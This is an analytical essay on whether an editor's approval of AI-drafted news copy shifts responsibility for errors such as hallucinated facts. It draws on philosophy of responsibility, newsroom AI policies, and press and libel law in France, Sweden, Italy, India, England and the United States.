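# Does human editorial sign-off really move responsibility for AI-generated content?

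## What an editor's approval is supposed to do

Editorial sign-off is a person's approval of a text for publication, whether or not that person has checked it. Newspapers relied on it long before computers could write. Now that language models draft news copy, publishers, regulators and AI companies point to sign-off when asked who is responsible for the text, reasoning that a human is responsible because a human approved it. European Union law includes a version of this idea, exempting some AI-written texts from labelling if a person has reviewed them and someone holds editorial responsibility.

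In an invented but ordinary case, a reporter at a regional newspaper pastes a council press release about a new school roof into an AI writing tool and asks for 200 words. The draft is accurate except for one sentence, which states that the roofing contractor paid a fine in 2023 for safety breaches. The press release mentions no fine, and there never was one. An editor with eleven other items waiting reads the draft, shortens the headline and clicks "approve", and the contractor telephones the next morning.

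Most of this is plausible. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that Business Insider's editor-in-chief has told staff they may use AI to draft stories. *Did I Really Say That?*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes AI distortions in an article by a former editor-in-chief.

The company that built the model is its developer. The newspaper company is both the publisher and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the model professionally. The reporter wrote the request, the model wrote the article, and the editor approved it. The reader knows none of this. The contractor, who has the grievance, had no part in producing or publishing the article.

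### Why the false sentence looks like the true ones

The fine is a fabrication, or "hallucination", a false statement invented by the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. It can learn spelling this way, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not memorised the date can only guess. A small contractor's record with the safety inspectorate is much the same sort of fact. The paper proves that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when used to classify statements as valid or invalid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

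Developers then refine the model in post-training, where they could in principle train it to stop guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally able one that admits uncertainty. The guesses also tend to be specific. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it was known, it gave three different wrong dates.

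Tone gives an editor little help in telling the invented fine from the cost of the roof. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 142 factual questions. Each model got every question once in full and once with the key reference missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is a weak warning, and the lack of one doesn't show that an answer is right. Those error rates come from short quiz questions put to models with reasoning turned down or off, so they shouldn't be read as error rates for news drafts. The finding about tone is the relevant one for editors.

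### What "responsible" can mean

The contractor's question, "Who is responsible for this?", has more than one correct answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reprints in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. He drank every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained to the end that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and courts held him criminally and civilly responsible.

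Anything that helped bring about a result, even a storm, is causally responsible for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) apply Hart's scheme to AI and suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The model's sentence and the editor's approval both pass this test, because the newspaper would not have printed the false sentence if the model had not written it or the editor had not approved it, and neither cancels the other's causal responsibility.

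Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. For an editor, these include refusing bad copy. Liability means that the law can require someone to pay or correct an error, or can punish them. It usually depends on fault, which a court looks for in a person's state of mind or lack of care. But Johnson notes that under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make it safe. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct, and blame makes no sense without it.

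An AI model lacks the capacity for legal or moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues observe that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and in their view it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. It can therefore be given tasks but never has a duty to do them. The model has only causal responsibility, which it keeps after an editor approves the text, so she cannot take responsibility over from it. If her approval moves any responsibility, it moves it from the developer, the reporter or the company.

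The contractor wants an explanation before any money changes hands. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks Hart's account is too preoccupied with blame and treats the ability to give reasons for what one did as more basic. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff separates explanation from blame with the example of a driver who admits hitting a parked car. The owner may demand an explanation at once but should hold back the blame, since the driver may have swerved to miss a child. If he swerved to miss a snail, the owner can then blame him. Answerability means owing that explanation, and Duff holds that it creates a presumption of liability which a good answer can defeat. For a publisher, answerability also includes correcting the record.

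An editor who clicked "approve" cannot deny having acted, as a driver who had blacked out could. Sign-off does this part of its job well, because it gives the contractor someone to ask. But the editor may not be able to tell him much. If the reporter had written the sentence, she could ask where the fine came from, and the reporter would produce a notebook or a court record, or have no answer. If she asks the model, she gets more generated text. Unless she checked the claim, she can explain only why she let the sentence through.

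The reader has no complaint to bring and wants to know whether to believe the item. Vouching means telling readers that a text can be relied on, and having grounds for saying so. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells someone something openly assumes responsibility for its truth, and so offers a reason for belief that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. As Schmitt reports Moran's position in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, this is a good reason only if the speaker is sincere and has done the work that the belief requires. Schmitt himself denies that an assurance alone gives any reason to believe, as opposed to a practical reason to trust the speaker. On either view, if the editor has not done the required work, the assurance gives readers of the roofing item no good reason to believe the report of the fine.

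### Moving responsibility, adding to it, or writing down a name

An editor's approval might shift responsibility to her from someone else. It might make her responsible alongside those who already were. Or it might only put her name on a record.

AI companies come closest to trying to move responsibility when they write their terms. OpenAI requires users to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate", before they share it (clause archived by ConductAtlas, 2026). Its *Sharing & publication policy* adds that "it is a human who must take ultimate responsibility" for published content. Such wording may settle whether OpenAI or the newspaper bears a loss in a dispute between the two. But the contractor signed nothing, and Porter and colleagues point out that parties to a contract owe contractual duties to each other and only in very limited cases to anyone else.

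Inside the newsroom, an editor's approval is more naturally described as adding responsibility than as moving it. The reporter still answers for the copy and the company still owns the newspaper, but the contractor can now complain to the editor as well.

A nominal editor is named as responsible but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to check the text or refuse it. Porter and colleagues propose that a role is fairly assigned when it is clearly described, fits the context, does not conflict with the person's other duties, and is achievable with the support available. The editor with eleven items waiting probably cannot achieve what her role requires, and if her employer also counts how fast she clears the queue, the role conflicts with her other duties too. Moral responsibility separately requires that she could have chosen otherwise and was in a position to foresee what would follow.

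A person can be blamed even where those conditions are missing. Researchers call that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash, or a "liability sink" where the burden is legal. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object that she alone carried the criminal liability.

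Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge this way. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gave 780 people a story in which a hospital's AI triage system misclassifies a patient, who dies. In one version a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, in another she stepped in only when necessary, and in a third she had no part once the system was running. Participants held the nurse far more responsible in the first two versions than in the third, with almost no difference between the first two. They held the AI system equally responsible in all three, whether or not the nurse had a role.

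In the second experiment, the researchers also varied whether anyone had meaningful control, which required that the system follow the reasons people would find decisive and that its behaviour be traceable to someone who understood its abilities and limits. When those conditions failed, participants put slightly more responsibility on the IT staff and the hospital board, but the share they gave the nurse, who was nearest the event, did not change. A death in hospital is very different from a wrong sentence about a roofer, and readers may be kinder to editors. Still, an editor with only nominal control has reason to worry about this result.

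### How newsrooms state the principle

British newspapers that belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) follow its Editors' Code, which requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate material and to correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence. In early 2026, IPSO's standards policy officer, Elizabeth Steigenberger, wrote in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the Code applies whatever tools a newsroom uses and that responsibility "always rests with the publisher", which is the company rather than the editor who approved the article. If the roofing contractor complained to IPSO, the newspaper would have to answer whether or not an editor had signed off, so under this rule approval doesn't move responsibility.

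American newsroom policies more often hold the journalists responsible. Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) requires its journalists and editors to review, verify and approve all AI-assisted material before publication, and holds its journalists "fully responsible" for accuracy. The required checking would justify that responsibility. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy*, which the journalism institute wrote for other newsrooms to adapt, has a weaker checking requirement. Journalists "remain responsible for everything we produce and publish", but they only "strive to verify" what AI has generated. The template also allows a newsroom to publish chatbot responses without prior human review, given safeguards and regular monitoring, and journalists remain responsible for those responses too.

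Some newsrooms avoid most of the difficulty of taking responsibility for AI-generated text by restricting its use. One contributor to a CJR collection on AI guidelines holds every journalist responsible for every word they publish, and tells staff not to use AI to write or edit a story from scratch. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* likewise makes writers and editors "directly responsible" and rules out stories drafted or edited with AI tools. Journalists can take responsibility for a story much more easily when a person wrote the words and can say where they came from.

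### The argument for sign-off

Policies that allow AI drafting need both a statement of who is responsible and an argument that an editor's approval makes the text fit to publish.

1. A named person approves the text before publication.
2. That person, or the publishing company, is liable if the text is false.
3. The approver has checked enough to know whether the text is true.
4. The newsroom finds errors and repairs them.
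5. Readers may therefore rely on the text as they would on edited work by a human writer.

A newsroom can keep a log to show that someone approved the text. Who is liable depends on press and libel law, which vary by country. Statutes don't provide the time, skill and access to sources that determine whether the approver checks the text well enough and whether the newsroom finds its errors.

Incentives are supposed to connect the law to the checking. Someone who could lose a job, a reputation and perhaps a lawsuit has reason to look things up. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reconstructs similar reasoning from the listener's side, that a speaker would be unlikely to give her listener a right to complain unless she could back up what she said. Bystanders can reason the same way, just as drivers expect other drivers to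 keep near the speed limit because the police can enforce it.

The analogy is good, but it also shows where the argument is weak. A driver can read the speedometer and slow down. An editor who dreads a libel suit may still have no time to look up a roofer's record, and nothing in the wording told her that this sentence needed checking. She may not bear the penalty either. If the company pays the damages and sets the staffing, the company has the incentive to prevent errors, but she is the one who approves the text. A court could make the newspaper compensate the contractor in full for a sentence that nobody checked, which would be just to the contractor but would not help the reader who had already believed it.

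Publishers have a commercial reason to want the argument to succeed. Research by Luca Cian and colleagues, summarised by UVA Darden, suggests that the more openly outlets disclose their use of AI, the less readers trust them, which makes quiet approval more attractive than a label. Readers may also assume that an editor has approved an article when no one has said so. In a study that PsyPost describes in *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests*, many participants who saw a byline crediting the article to AI still assumed that a human had been involved in some way.

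## Press laws that name one person as answerable

The roofing contractor may never find out which editor clicked "approve". Several countries addressed this problem long before language models by requiring each newspaper to appoint one person whom the courts could hold liable for whatever it printed. That person is liable because of their position, regardless of what they read and usually regardless of who approved the article.

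The Supreme Court of India explained in *Ahaji C. H. Mohammad Koya Vs T. K. S. M. A. Muthukoya* (1978) that lawmakers wanted to avoid multiple lawsuits and doubt about who was liable, so they made one member of staff, the editor, answerable for everything in the paper. Someone with a grievance could then sue the editor without a "fishing or roving enquiry" into how the newsroom divided its work. France, Sweden and Italy also give the complainant a definite person to pursue, but their laws differ on what that person can plead in defence and whether the reporter is also liable.

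### France: the director first, then the others

Under Article 6 of the French press law of 29 July 1881, every press publication must have a *directeur de la publication*, or publication director. The company has little choice over who this is. Legifrance's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse* (2018), the official consolidated text, automatically gives the post to an individual who owns the publishing company or holds most of its capital or votes. In other companies, the legal representative is the director. Directors must be adults in possession of their civil rights, although a sixteen-year-old may run a periodical produced by volunteers. The printer risks a fine for every issue that omits the director's name. At a regional newspaper, the director would be someone at the top of the company, who would probably never see an item about a school roof.

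Article 42, which the French Sénat reprinted in an annex in 2011, sets the order in which people become liable as principal offenders. Publication directors and publishers come first. If there are none, the authors are liable, then the printers, and finally the people who sold, distributed or posted up the text. French lawyers call this a cascade. Even when the paper has a director, the author is tried as an accomplice under Article 43, and the owner answers for damages under Article 44.

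One reason to put the director ahead of the writer is that an unpublished libel does no public harm. A commentator of 1881, quoted in the Sénat's 2016 report on the press law, located the offence in publication. The same report gives the penalty for defamation as a fine of €12,000. A law of June 2000 removed prison terms from most of the offences in the 1881 law, including defamation.

The director must also publish replies from people named in the newspaper. Under Article 13, the director of a daily has three days to print a reply, free of charge, in the same place and the same type as the original article. The reply can be as long as the article, or up to fifty lines if the article was shorter. A director who refuses faces a fine of €3,750. The contractor might value the right of reply more than a libel action, since he could put his denial in front of the newspaper's readers within the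 week without proving that anyone was at fault.

The director's defences are narrow. *Radio France v. France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004, concerned the broadcasting version of the rule. In 1997 the station France Info had repeatedly broadcast a report, based on a magazine article, that a former official had supervised the deportation of a thousand Jews in 1942. French courts convicted the journalist and the publication director, Michel Boyon, who objected that the law presumed his guilt. The European court accepted the presumption because Boyon could have rebutted it. He could have shown that the journalist had acted in good faith, or that nobody had fixed the words before the broadcast, but neither defence depends on what the director himself had read or checked.

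### Sweden: one publisher and nobody else

Chapter 8 of Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, places criminal liability for a periodical's contents on its *ansvarig utgivare*, or responsible publisher. This is an individual, often the editor-in-chief, and not the company. With narrow exceptions, a court cannot punish anyone else, including the reporter who wrote a defamatory article and the desk editor who approved it. Swedish lawyers call this principle *ensamansvar*, or sole responsibility.

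Sweden's special rules for periodicals date back to 1812, according to *Utgivningsbevis* (2023), a guide from the magazine publishers' association Sveriges Tidskrifter. They cover any title meant to appear at least four times a year, and an authority must confirm that there is no obstacle to publication before the title appears. The responsible publisher must be an adult who lives in Sweden and isn't bankrupt. Nothing may appear in the periodical against the publisher's will, and any contract term the owner uses to restrict that power is void.

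In exchange, the publisher can't plead ignorance, because a court treats everything in the paper as though the publisher had known about it and agreed to it. The publisher can still argue that the article was lawful, for instance because it was true and justifiable to print. Redrafting hasn't changed this basic scheme. The amending texts in Svensk författningssamling (2018), the official statute series, and in Svensk författningssamling (2022) both still refer to Chapter 8 for liability. Lawmakers have softened the rule for online archives. The government, Regeringen, proposed that under certain conditions a publisher should not answer for material that has been in a database, such as a newspaper's website, for more than a year, and the change took effect in 2019.

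Of the four countries, Sweden comes closest to what people mean when they say that a human "takes over" responsibility. Liability moves from the reporter and the desk editor to the responsible publisher. But it moves when the owner appoints the publisher, perhaps years before the article exists, so nobody's liability changes when the desk editor clicks "approve".

The complainant also needs a court that will apply the system. A live television programme accused a businessman of organised crime in the media and advertising sectors. Swedish courts declined to hear his defamation case because the broadcast reached viewers by way of Britain, although the programme was in Swedish and its audience was almost entirely Swedish. In *Arlewin v. Sweden* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden had denied him access to a court.

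### Italy: from holding the post to failing to control

Article 57 of Italy's 1930 penal code originally made the *direttore responsabile*, or responsible director, of a periodical liable "for that reason alone" for any crime committed through it. This was hard to reconcile with the 1948 constitution, which made criminal responsibility personal. The Senato della Repubblica's *Modifica dell'articolo 1 della legge 4 marzo 1958, n. 127* recounts that the Constitutional Court let the article stand in 1956 but called for its text to be revised to bring it closer to the constitution. Parliament rewrote it in 1958.

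The Senato della Repubblica's *Modificazioni alle disposizioni del Codice penale* (1957), the bill that preceded the law, contains the new wording. A responsible director or deputy commits an offence by failing to exercise "the control necessary to prevent" crimes through publication. If such a crime occurs, the court punishes the director for negligence, with the penalty for that crime reduced by up to a third. The author remains separately liable. A director can defend herself by showing that she exercised the necessary control, so Italy is the only one of the four countries where the rule's wording directly concerns checking.

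Italy's 1948 press law requires every periodical to have a responsible director, who must ordinarily be a registered journalist. Courts have disagreed about whether Article 57 covers online newspapers, where much AI-drafted copy would appear. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, has applied it to them since widening its definition of "press" in 2015. But an appeal court in Milan refused to apply it to four online titles, according to Blitz Quotidiano, a news site whose own director was among the defendants.

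The European Court of Human Rights considered the limits of this duty in *Belpietro v. Italy* (2013). In 2004 the newspaper *Il Giornale* printed an article in which a senator attacked prosecutors in Palermo. The trial court acquitted Maurizio Belpietro, the responsible director, but an appeal court convicted him of failing to exercise control. It gave him a suspended four-month prison sentence and ordered him to pay damages. The European Court accepted that a director must control what he prints even when a senator wrote it, but found that the prison sentence was disproportionate and therefore violated his freedom of expression. In 2021 Italy's Constitutional Court struck down mandatory prison terms for press defamation, leaving imprisonment only for exceptionally serious cases.

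### India: a printed name as evidence

India's *Press and Registration of Books Act, 1867* defined the editor as the person who "controls the selection of the matter" in a newspaper, and it required every copy to carry the editor's name. Under section 7, which applied for more than 150 years, a copy bearing that name was sufficient evidence, "unless the contrary be proved", that the person had edited every part of the issue. Minors and people who ordinarily lived abroad could not edit a newspaper. A person wrongly named as editor could go before a magistrate and declare the mistake.

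The presumption applied to the person whose name was printed as editor, so people with grander titles often fell outside it. C. H. Mohammad Koya, the politician in the 1978 case, was chief editor of the Muslim League's daily *Chandrika*. He had raised money for the paper in the Gulf states, but he told the courts that he was chief editor in name only and had nothing to do with the editorial work. A defeated rival wanted to overturn his election because of what *Chandrika* had printed, but each issue named another man, Aboobaker, as its editor. The Supreme Court found that the Act did not recognise the office of chief editor and that the presumption applied only to Aboobaker.

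The Supreme Court of India took the same approach in *Jaideep Bose versus M/s. Bid and Hammer Auctioneers Private Limited* (2025). An auction house had accused fourteen people over articles that questioned whether its paintings were genuine. One was the editorial director of the company that owned the newspapers. The judges did not give him immunity, but because the presumption did not apply to him, the auction house had to make specific allegations about his part in selecting the articles. It had alleged only that he oversaw the content, so the judges ended the case against him.

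*Newspaper Owner Cannot Be Prosecuted for Defamation Without Specific Allegations* (Ojha, 2026) describes a High Court ruling of March 2026. The newspaper *Dainik Jagran* had reported that Prem Kumar, who ran a computer repair shop, was working for militants and had supplied a vehicle for an attack. Kumar complained that nobody had verified this. The judge released the owner, since Kumar had made no specific allegation about his role, and sent the named editor of the Jammu edition to trial. Kumar therefore had a defendant, as lawmakers had intended when they created the presumption, but he still had no verdict in a case that a magistrate had begun in April 2017.

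India has since dropped the presumption. The Gazette of India's *The Press and Registration of Periodicals Act, 2023* (2023) repealed the 1867 Act and took effect in March 2024. Periodicals must still print the name of their editor, now defined as the person who decides what to publish, but the Act has no equivalent of section 7. Cases already before the courts continue under the old rules. In later cases, a complainant can still point to the printed name but can't rely on a special presumption that the person edited everything in the issue.

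### Editors hired to go to prison

A newspaper that must name one person as legally answerable may choose someone it can spare. In imperial Germany, being that person became a recognised occupation. The Press Act of 1874 required each periodical to name a responsible editor and directed the courts to punish that editor as the perpetrator unless special circumstances ruled this out. Papers that expected prosecution, including Social Democratic ones, employed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", whose main duty was to serve the prison sentence while the people who ran the paper kept working.

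French newspapers had already done much the same with the *gérant*, the manager whom earlier press laws made liable. Critics called such managers men of straw, and lawmakers responded by trying to make the manager more than a figurehead. A law of July 1828 required managers to supervise and direct the editing themselves, to own a share in the business, and to put up at least a quarter of the security deposit that newspapers then lodged with the state. One of them also had to sign the original of each issue, a rough equivalent of clicking "approve" today. In September 1835 parliament raised the manager's part of the deposit to a third.

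The law of 1881 abolished the deposit and, with it, the manager's personal stake. The original text, reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la Liberté de la Presse* (2022), assigns the duties to a *gérant* (manager), who did not have to be the owner. This made it possible to use straw men until an ordinance of August 1944 replaced the manager with the publication director and tied the post to the people who own or head the company. The problem persisted, and in 1984 the Sénat was examining penalties for *prête-noms*, people who lend their names to conceal who controls a newspaper.

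Publishers also got around the rules by appointing a member of parliament, whose immunity meant that prosecutors could not easily bring charges. Article 6 of the French law now gives a publisher whose director has parliamentary immunity one month to appoint a co-director who does not have it. In Italy, a deputy director takes over as the responsible person. Press laws in German states such as North Rhine-Westphalia exclude anyone who cannot be criminally prosecuted without restriction. Germany's 1874 Act had already punished publishers who knowingly let a paper name a false editor.

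Sweden's law deals most directly with nominal editors. The owner is liable instead of the responsible publisher if the owner made the appointment only for show, or if the publisher plainly could not exercise the powers of the post. A newspaper that applied the same principle to AI copy would have to ask whether the editor with eleven items waiting had any real power to hold one back.

These reforms made it harder to offer the courts a defendant who was unreachable, powerless or fictitious, but they provide much weaker evidence that anyone read the paper. A French manager's signature on an issue in 1830 did not show whether he had checked any of its claims, and a publication director's name at the foot of a page today does not show this either.

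### Whether certain liability leads to checking

Defenders of these laws reasonably reply that the incentive to check works even on a publisher who can't read everything herself, because she can hire careful staff, pay for legal advice and hold back doubtful copy. A law that punished only those who had read the article would reward her for not reading it. Holding her liable because of her position could therefore lead to more checking than making liability depend on who had checked the article.

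The straw editors count against this reply, but less than they seem to. Many of them went to prison for political articles that their newspapers intended to print, so better checking would not have prevented those offences. By contrast, a newspaper gains nothing from printing an invented fine, and its owners would much rather have caught the error. The *Sitzredakteur* does show that a penalty has little effect on people who can arrange for someone else to bear it.

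Modern French and Swedish law mostly puts the penalty on people with power over the newspaper, so the incentive should work better there. Its effect still depends heavily on what defence the law allows. An Italian director has a reason to run a system of control and keep proof of it, because that proof could acquit her. Such proof doesn't help a Swedish publisher, who has to reduce the number of unlawful articles by whatever method works. India's old presumption sometimes gave an editor a reason to stay uninvolved. In *K.D. Ghouri Vs Nanik Ram K. Israni*, a magistrate cleared the chief editor, printer and publisher of a daily over a grossly defamatory 1965 article because he had been absent when it appeared, a decision the complainant challenged. An Italian prosecutor might have treated the same absence as part of the offence.

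The size of a newspaper is also a problem. In a 1982 case, the Corte costituzionale, Italy's Constitutional Court, recorded a defence argument that the press rules took shape before large dailies existed and still reflected a need for one definite person to blame, dating back to the "responsible manager" in the Piedmontese press edict of 1848. Article 57 survived, but the practical objection is sound because no director of a national daily can personally control every line of it. A tool that lets each reporter produce more drafts makes such control even harder.

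One proposed amendment, printed by Blitz Quotidiano, would have let directors delegate control to professional journalists, taking account of the paper's size and circulation. The delegation had to be in writing, with a verifiable date and the delegate's acceptance. This would have moved the duty closer to the people who handle the copy. It could also have created a new layer of nominal editors, because delegates had to be suitable for the work but there was no limit on how many articles each could take on.

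This history does not show how much checking the laws have produced. Article 57 trials come closest to examining it, but they begin only after a newspaper has printed something that a prosecutor considers criminal. A false sentence that harms no one's reputation, or whose victim never complains, does not appear in the case law.

An Italian Senate bill from the late 1990s would have kept the director or publisher liable only where they could not identify the author responsible for the article. That rule works well enough when a person wrote the words. In the roofing case, the newspaper could name the reporter who asked for 200 words, but he did not write the sentence about the fine, and he may have been as unaware as the editor that it was false.

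## What libel law has required publishers to check

The press laws of France, Sweden and Italy assign responsibility by a person's position, while libel law allows a claim against anyone who helped to publish a damaging falsehood. In some countries the person suing must also prove what the defendant knew or how carelessly they worked. An editor who never opened the draft may therefore be legally worse off than one who checked it, no worse off, or occasionally better off.

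### Repeating a statement counts as publishing it

According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), an American claimant generally has to prove that a factual claim was both false and defamatory, that the defendant published it to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that damage followed. A statement is defamatory if it would make people think substantially worse of someone. Showing the words to one other person counts as publication.

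In England the claimant must show that the words were defamatory, referred to them and reached someone else. Since 2013 they must also show that the words caused, or are likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. For a business trading for profit, that means serious financial loss, so if the roofing contractor sued as a company, he would need evidence of lost work. The newspaper would have the burden of proving that the report of the fine was true, which it could not do.

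Under the repetition rule, a defendant cannot escape liability by proving that they only repeated what someone else said. A newspaper that quotes a neighbour's accusation has to defend the accusation itself. American judges have explained the rule by presuming that a person who repeats a libel endorses it.

The rule makes "the AI wrote it" a poor defence, because the newspaper still published the words. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* quotes Joseph Meadows, a defamation lawyer, who thinks a journalist is clearly a publisher even after only lightly editing AI output. He is less sure about a fully automatic process.

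A Beijing court has held that people who use generative AI remain responsible for verifying what they publish. According to MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (31 March 2026), an individual circulated an AI-generated video that damaged a livestreaming company's reputation, and argued that AI was the author. The court rejected this defence and ordered a public apology on social media and compensation for economic losses. The defendant was not a news organisation and no editor had approved the video, but a newspaper would presumably find the argument even harder to make, because it employs people to verify what it publishes.

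In English law, the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to printers, distributors and others on the margins of publication who took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a libel. Authors, editors and commercial publishers can't use it, and the Act defines an editor as anyone with editorial responsibility for the content or the decision to publish it. The person who clicks "approve" on the roofing item meets that definition whether or not she read it. The contractor could therefore sue her too, but her approval doesn't release the reporter or the company.

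### England: liability without fault, then defences

The leading English case on accidental libel is *Hulton v. Jones* (1910). The *Sunday Chronicle* had printed a satirical piece about a festival in Dieppe, in which an Englishman called Artemus Jones was having an affair with a French woman. The publisher said it had invented the name, but a London barrister was also called Artemus Jones, and readers testified that they had believed the story was about him. The House of Lords held that the publisher was liable if reasonable readers would take the article to refer to a real person, whatever the publisher had intended.

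A name that a language model invents for a story can easily match a real person's in the same way. Anna Melton, a former journalist who works in public relations, believed this might have happened to her. In August 2025 the *Daily Mail* published a confessional article under the byline "Anna Melton", in which the supposed author admitted taking cocaine at a child's birthday party. The supposed author had a husband in IT and young sons, as does the real Melton. Melton's mother read the article in the paper and phoned her.

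Melton's own solicitor described the case on the legal blog Inforrm. Melton alleged that AI could have generated the article. The publisher, Associated Newspapers, denied this, but said in its first reply that it had made up the name and that the piece was entirely fictitious. IPSO, the press complaints body, took no action. Melton then began libel proceedings, and the company made an offer of amends. Under the settlement in *Melton v. Associated Newspapers* (2026), it agreed to take the article down permanently, apologise online and in print, promise not to repeat the allegations, and pay substantial damages and her costs.

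No court found that AI wrote the article, so the case should not be cited as an AI libel. It is relevant here because, once readers reasonably took the article to be about Melton, the company's liability was the same whether a staff member or a model had invented the confession.

An offer of amends is a statutory procedure in which a publisher admits a mistake and offers to print a suitable correction and apology and to pay compensation and costs. A judge sets the amount if the two sides cannot agree. If the claimant refuses, the offer becomes a defence unless she proves that the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement referred to her and was both false and defamatory. English judges have read "reason to believe" narrowly, so ordinary carelessness does not defeat the defence. A newspaper that approved an AI fabrication unread could probably still use the procedure, but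 it would have to pay compensation, which a prompt offer usually reduces.

A publisher sued over a false statement can try the public interest defence. Under section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, the defendant must show that the statement was, or was part of, a statement on a matter of public interest, and that the defendant "reasonably believed" that publishing it was in the public interest. According to the Act's official notes, Parliament based the section on an earlier defence from *Reynolds v. Times Newspapers*. Lovell (2019), in *A closer look at the public interest defence*, describes the typical defendant as a professional journalist who has published an investigation.

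Checking matters most to the second requirement. The judges in *Reynolds* listed factors to consider, including the source of the information, the steps taken to verify it, and whether the journalist had asked the claimant for comment. Judges no longer treat the list as a set of tests a publisher must pass, but they still consider this kind of conduct. In the first case to examine the new defence in detail, a man sued the father of a woman who had accused him of rape. Farrer & Co's *Is it interesting?* concludes from the case that a general public interest in the subject is not enough, and that courts will give great weight to whether the defendant's belief was reasonable.

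An editor who approved the roofing item unread could hardly claim to have believed that publishing the fine was in the public interest, let alone that her belief was reasonable, because she didn't know the article mentioned a fine. The newspaper might rely on the reporter's belief instead, but he would have to explain why he trusted a claim that was not in the press release. English law imposes no general duty to check, in the sense that a libel claimant does not have to prove that the publisher failed to do so, but a publisher that has not checked has much less to say in its defence.

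### The United States: fault comes first

In 1964, the Supreme Court changed American libel law in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* by requiring public officials who sue to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of spite. An Alabama city commissioner had sued over errors in a civil-rights advertisement. Nobody at the newspaper had checked the advertisement against the paper's own news reports, and the employee who approved it had relied on the good reputations of the people listed as sponsors. The Court looked for actual malice in the people responsible for publishing the advertisement, and held that correct information in the newspaper's files was not enough to prove it.

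The rule now also covers public figures, meaning people who are generally famous or who have stepped into a particular public controversy. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court settled what private people have to prove. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth shot dead by a policeman. *American Opinion*, the magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society, called him a "Leninist", falsely implied that he had a criminal record and described him as an architect of a plot to frame the officer. The managing editor knew nothing about Gertz beyond what the article said, and he verified none of it. He still added an introduction saying that the writer had "conducted extensive research", and he wrote a hostile caption for Gertz's photograph. In his defense, he cited the writer's reputation and past accuracy.

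This is almost exactly the editorial sign-off newsrooms now propose for AI, an assurance to readers with no checking. The Court held that states could let private people win libel suits on an easier standard than actual malice, as long as they did not impose liability without fault. It reasoned that private people have less chance to answer back in public and have not invited attention by seeking office or influence. Most states chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

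The Court also held that private people who don't prove actual malice can be compensated only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost money. Justice White dissented. He thought a publisher is never really without fault when it circulates a falsehood that nobody required it to publish, a view close to the English position. The majority was more worried that strict liability would deter newspapers from publishing true stories.

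The actual malice standard gives an editor much less reason to check than the negligence standard does, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) shows. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read out a union member's sworn answers in a televised speech. One answer falsely accused a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, of taking money from a union boss. St. Amant had no personal knowledge of Thompson's activities and did not ask people at the union office who might have known. He also thought, wrongly, that he wasn't responsible because he was quoting someone else.

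The Louisiana Supreme Court considered St. Amant's failure to check reckless. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a claimant needs evidence that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the publication. The test is not whether a reasonably prudent person would have investigated. Justice Fortas, dissenting, thought that St. Amant had a duty to check, and would have protected him if he had checked in good faith and still got it wrong. Fortas's rule would have given public officials what advocates of AI sign-off usually promise, which is that someone checks a claim before it is published.

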